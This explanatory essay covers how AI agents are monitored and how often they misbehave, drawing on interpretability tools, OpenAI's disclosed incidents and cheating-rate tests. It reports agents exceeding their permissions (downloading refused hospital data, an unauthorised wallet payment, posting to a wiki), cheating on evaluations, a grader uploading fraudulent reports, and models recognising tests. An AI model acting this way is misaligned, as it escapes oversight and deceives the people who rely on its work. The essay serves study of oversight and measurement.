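Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

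Internal inspection examines a model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate them into text. One language model turns a set of activations into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Both models are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. A description that left out everything important would lead to a poor reconstruction, so the descriptions tend to become more informative during training.

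Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases where the activations indicated that the model was in a test, although the model's output did not mention it. The researchers checked their case studies with independent methods, which matters because the training rewards reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions.

Lindsey's team has shifted its main effort from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can help within about 18 months. Tools that produce text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar turn towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

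A monitor used as the primary defence would also raise mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare, as in the example of the invented clinic. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, and the monitor catches 90% of those runs and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others, fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. The monitor could still be useful for choosing which runs another check should examine.

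### OpenAI's 19 published incidents

In September 2026, OpenAI published reports of six incidents of misbehaving agents, the first under its new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most took place in May or June.

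OpenAI classed two of the four newest cases as critical. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In a less serious case, a model made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. OpenAI didn't discover the payment until September. These were failures of reliability as well as safety, since doing the intended job includes staying within its limits.

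In the hospital-data case, another AI model graded the agent's work and marked some of the responses as correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that such mistakes teach models to cheat, because training rewards whatever the grader accepts. Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 30% of the time, while cheating always succeeds unless the grader notices. Cheating then earns more reward than honest work if the grader catches less than 70% of it. In the most recent incident, on 6 October, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

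OpenAI says it has since strengthened its security, improved its grading, cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended monitoring to all of that activity. As with recalls of medical devices, more monitoring will probably uncover more incidents, even if the agents behave better. The four newest cases all happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three only in August or September.

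The number of published incidents also depends on what a company decides to disclose. OpenAI acknowledged not disclosing an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Outside researchers made it public after finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. In October Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by Claude, listed on its *Alignment* page. A developer that has published nothing may have safer agents, weaker monitoring or less willingness to disclose incidents, so ranking developers by number of disclosures would be misleading.

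A company could estimate how much misbehaviour its monitors miss by adding known examples to its records and counting how many the monitors find. If they found 16 of 20, the 19 published incidents would suggest a total of about 24, compared with about 95 if they found only 4. The estimate assumes that the planted examples are as hard to spot as the real ones.

Detecting some of the missed cases may not require better technology. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an independent collection, concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident it lists, if someone had applied such monitoring. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 complaints posted by users, but they are unverified and there is no count of total use.

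### How often agents cheat

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because every model gets the same tasks and the same scrutiny. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. According to 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), each of the five models in the institute's cybersecurity study had 475 runs. The share of runs with attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

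Cheating also makes test results less reliable, because a model can appear to have solved a problem that it only bypassed. AISI therefore has people review the runs before it publishes capability results. This risk-management practice improves the quality of the data on the model's abilities but does not change the model itself.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers more developers. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table shows some of the 20 models.

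| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are too imprecise to rank the leading models with confidence (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the difference between them and the last two is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes them harder for outsiders to check. It pays for the public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy, but sells private tests to the same developers.

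A low score may also overstate how well a model behaves elsewhere, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in one. Anthropic's inspection of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that it can recognise tests. Cheating is only one kind of failure. Another is following instructions that someone has hidden in material the agent reads, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting it.

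### Whether safety frameworks explain the differences

Large AI developers have safety frameworks, policies for identifying dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards those capabilities require. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses three tracked areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers cyber offence, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research, and self-replication.

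These frameworks deal mainly with severe harm, so a developer could follow one carefully and still release an agent that cuts corners on ordinary work. OpenAI has said that it needs an approach broader than its current framework, in a statement quoted by the blog thezvi.

Differences between models from the same company also suggest that frameworks aren't the main explanation. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Claude Opus 5 more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. A company-wide policy could explain these gaps only if the company changed it between the two models or applied it to them differently. The ranking of companies isn't consistent either. In AISI's July results, all three OpenAI models cheated more often than the two from Anthropic, but OpenAI's newer models have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests.

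AISI attributes cheating largely to training techniques, including those meant to make models behave as intended, and not to capability alone. That seems the better explanation. User instructions also have some effect. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and the strictest wording cut their average cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four of the models cheated more with an instruction than without one.

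Risk management could still matter if it leads a company to change its training. OpenAI tightened its grading and monitoring after the summer's incidents, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8% in the autumn. These changes may have contributed to the score, but GPT-6.2 Astra probably differed from its predecessors in many other ways. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a smaller model, one with the old grading and one with the new, and give both the same tests.

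The most important missing figure is the total number of agent runs, because nineteen incidents would be a poor record in a thousand runs but a remarkably good one in a billion. Outsiders also don't know what share of runs each company monitors, what share of known failures its monitors miss, or which releases were delayed or changed under its framework.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measures of how well people oversee agents' actions, and includes a snapshot from inside the company. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices and report incidents. If several developers published incidents per million runs, using the same definitions and comparable monitoring, researchers could compare agents roughly as they compare robotaxis by crashes per mile.
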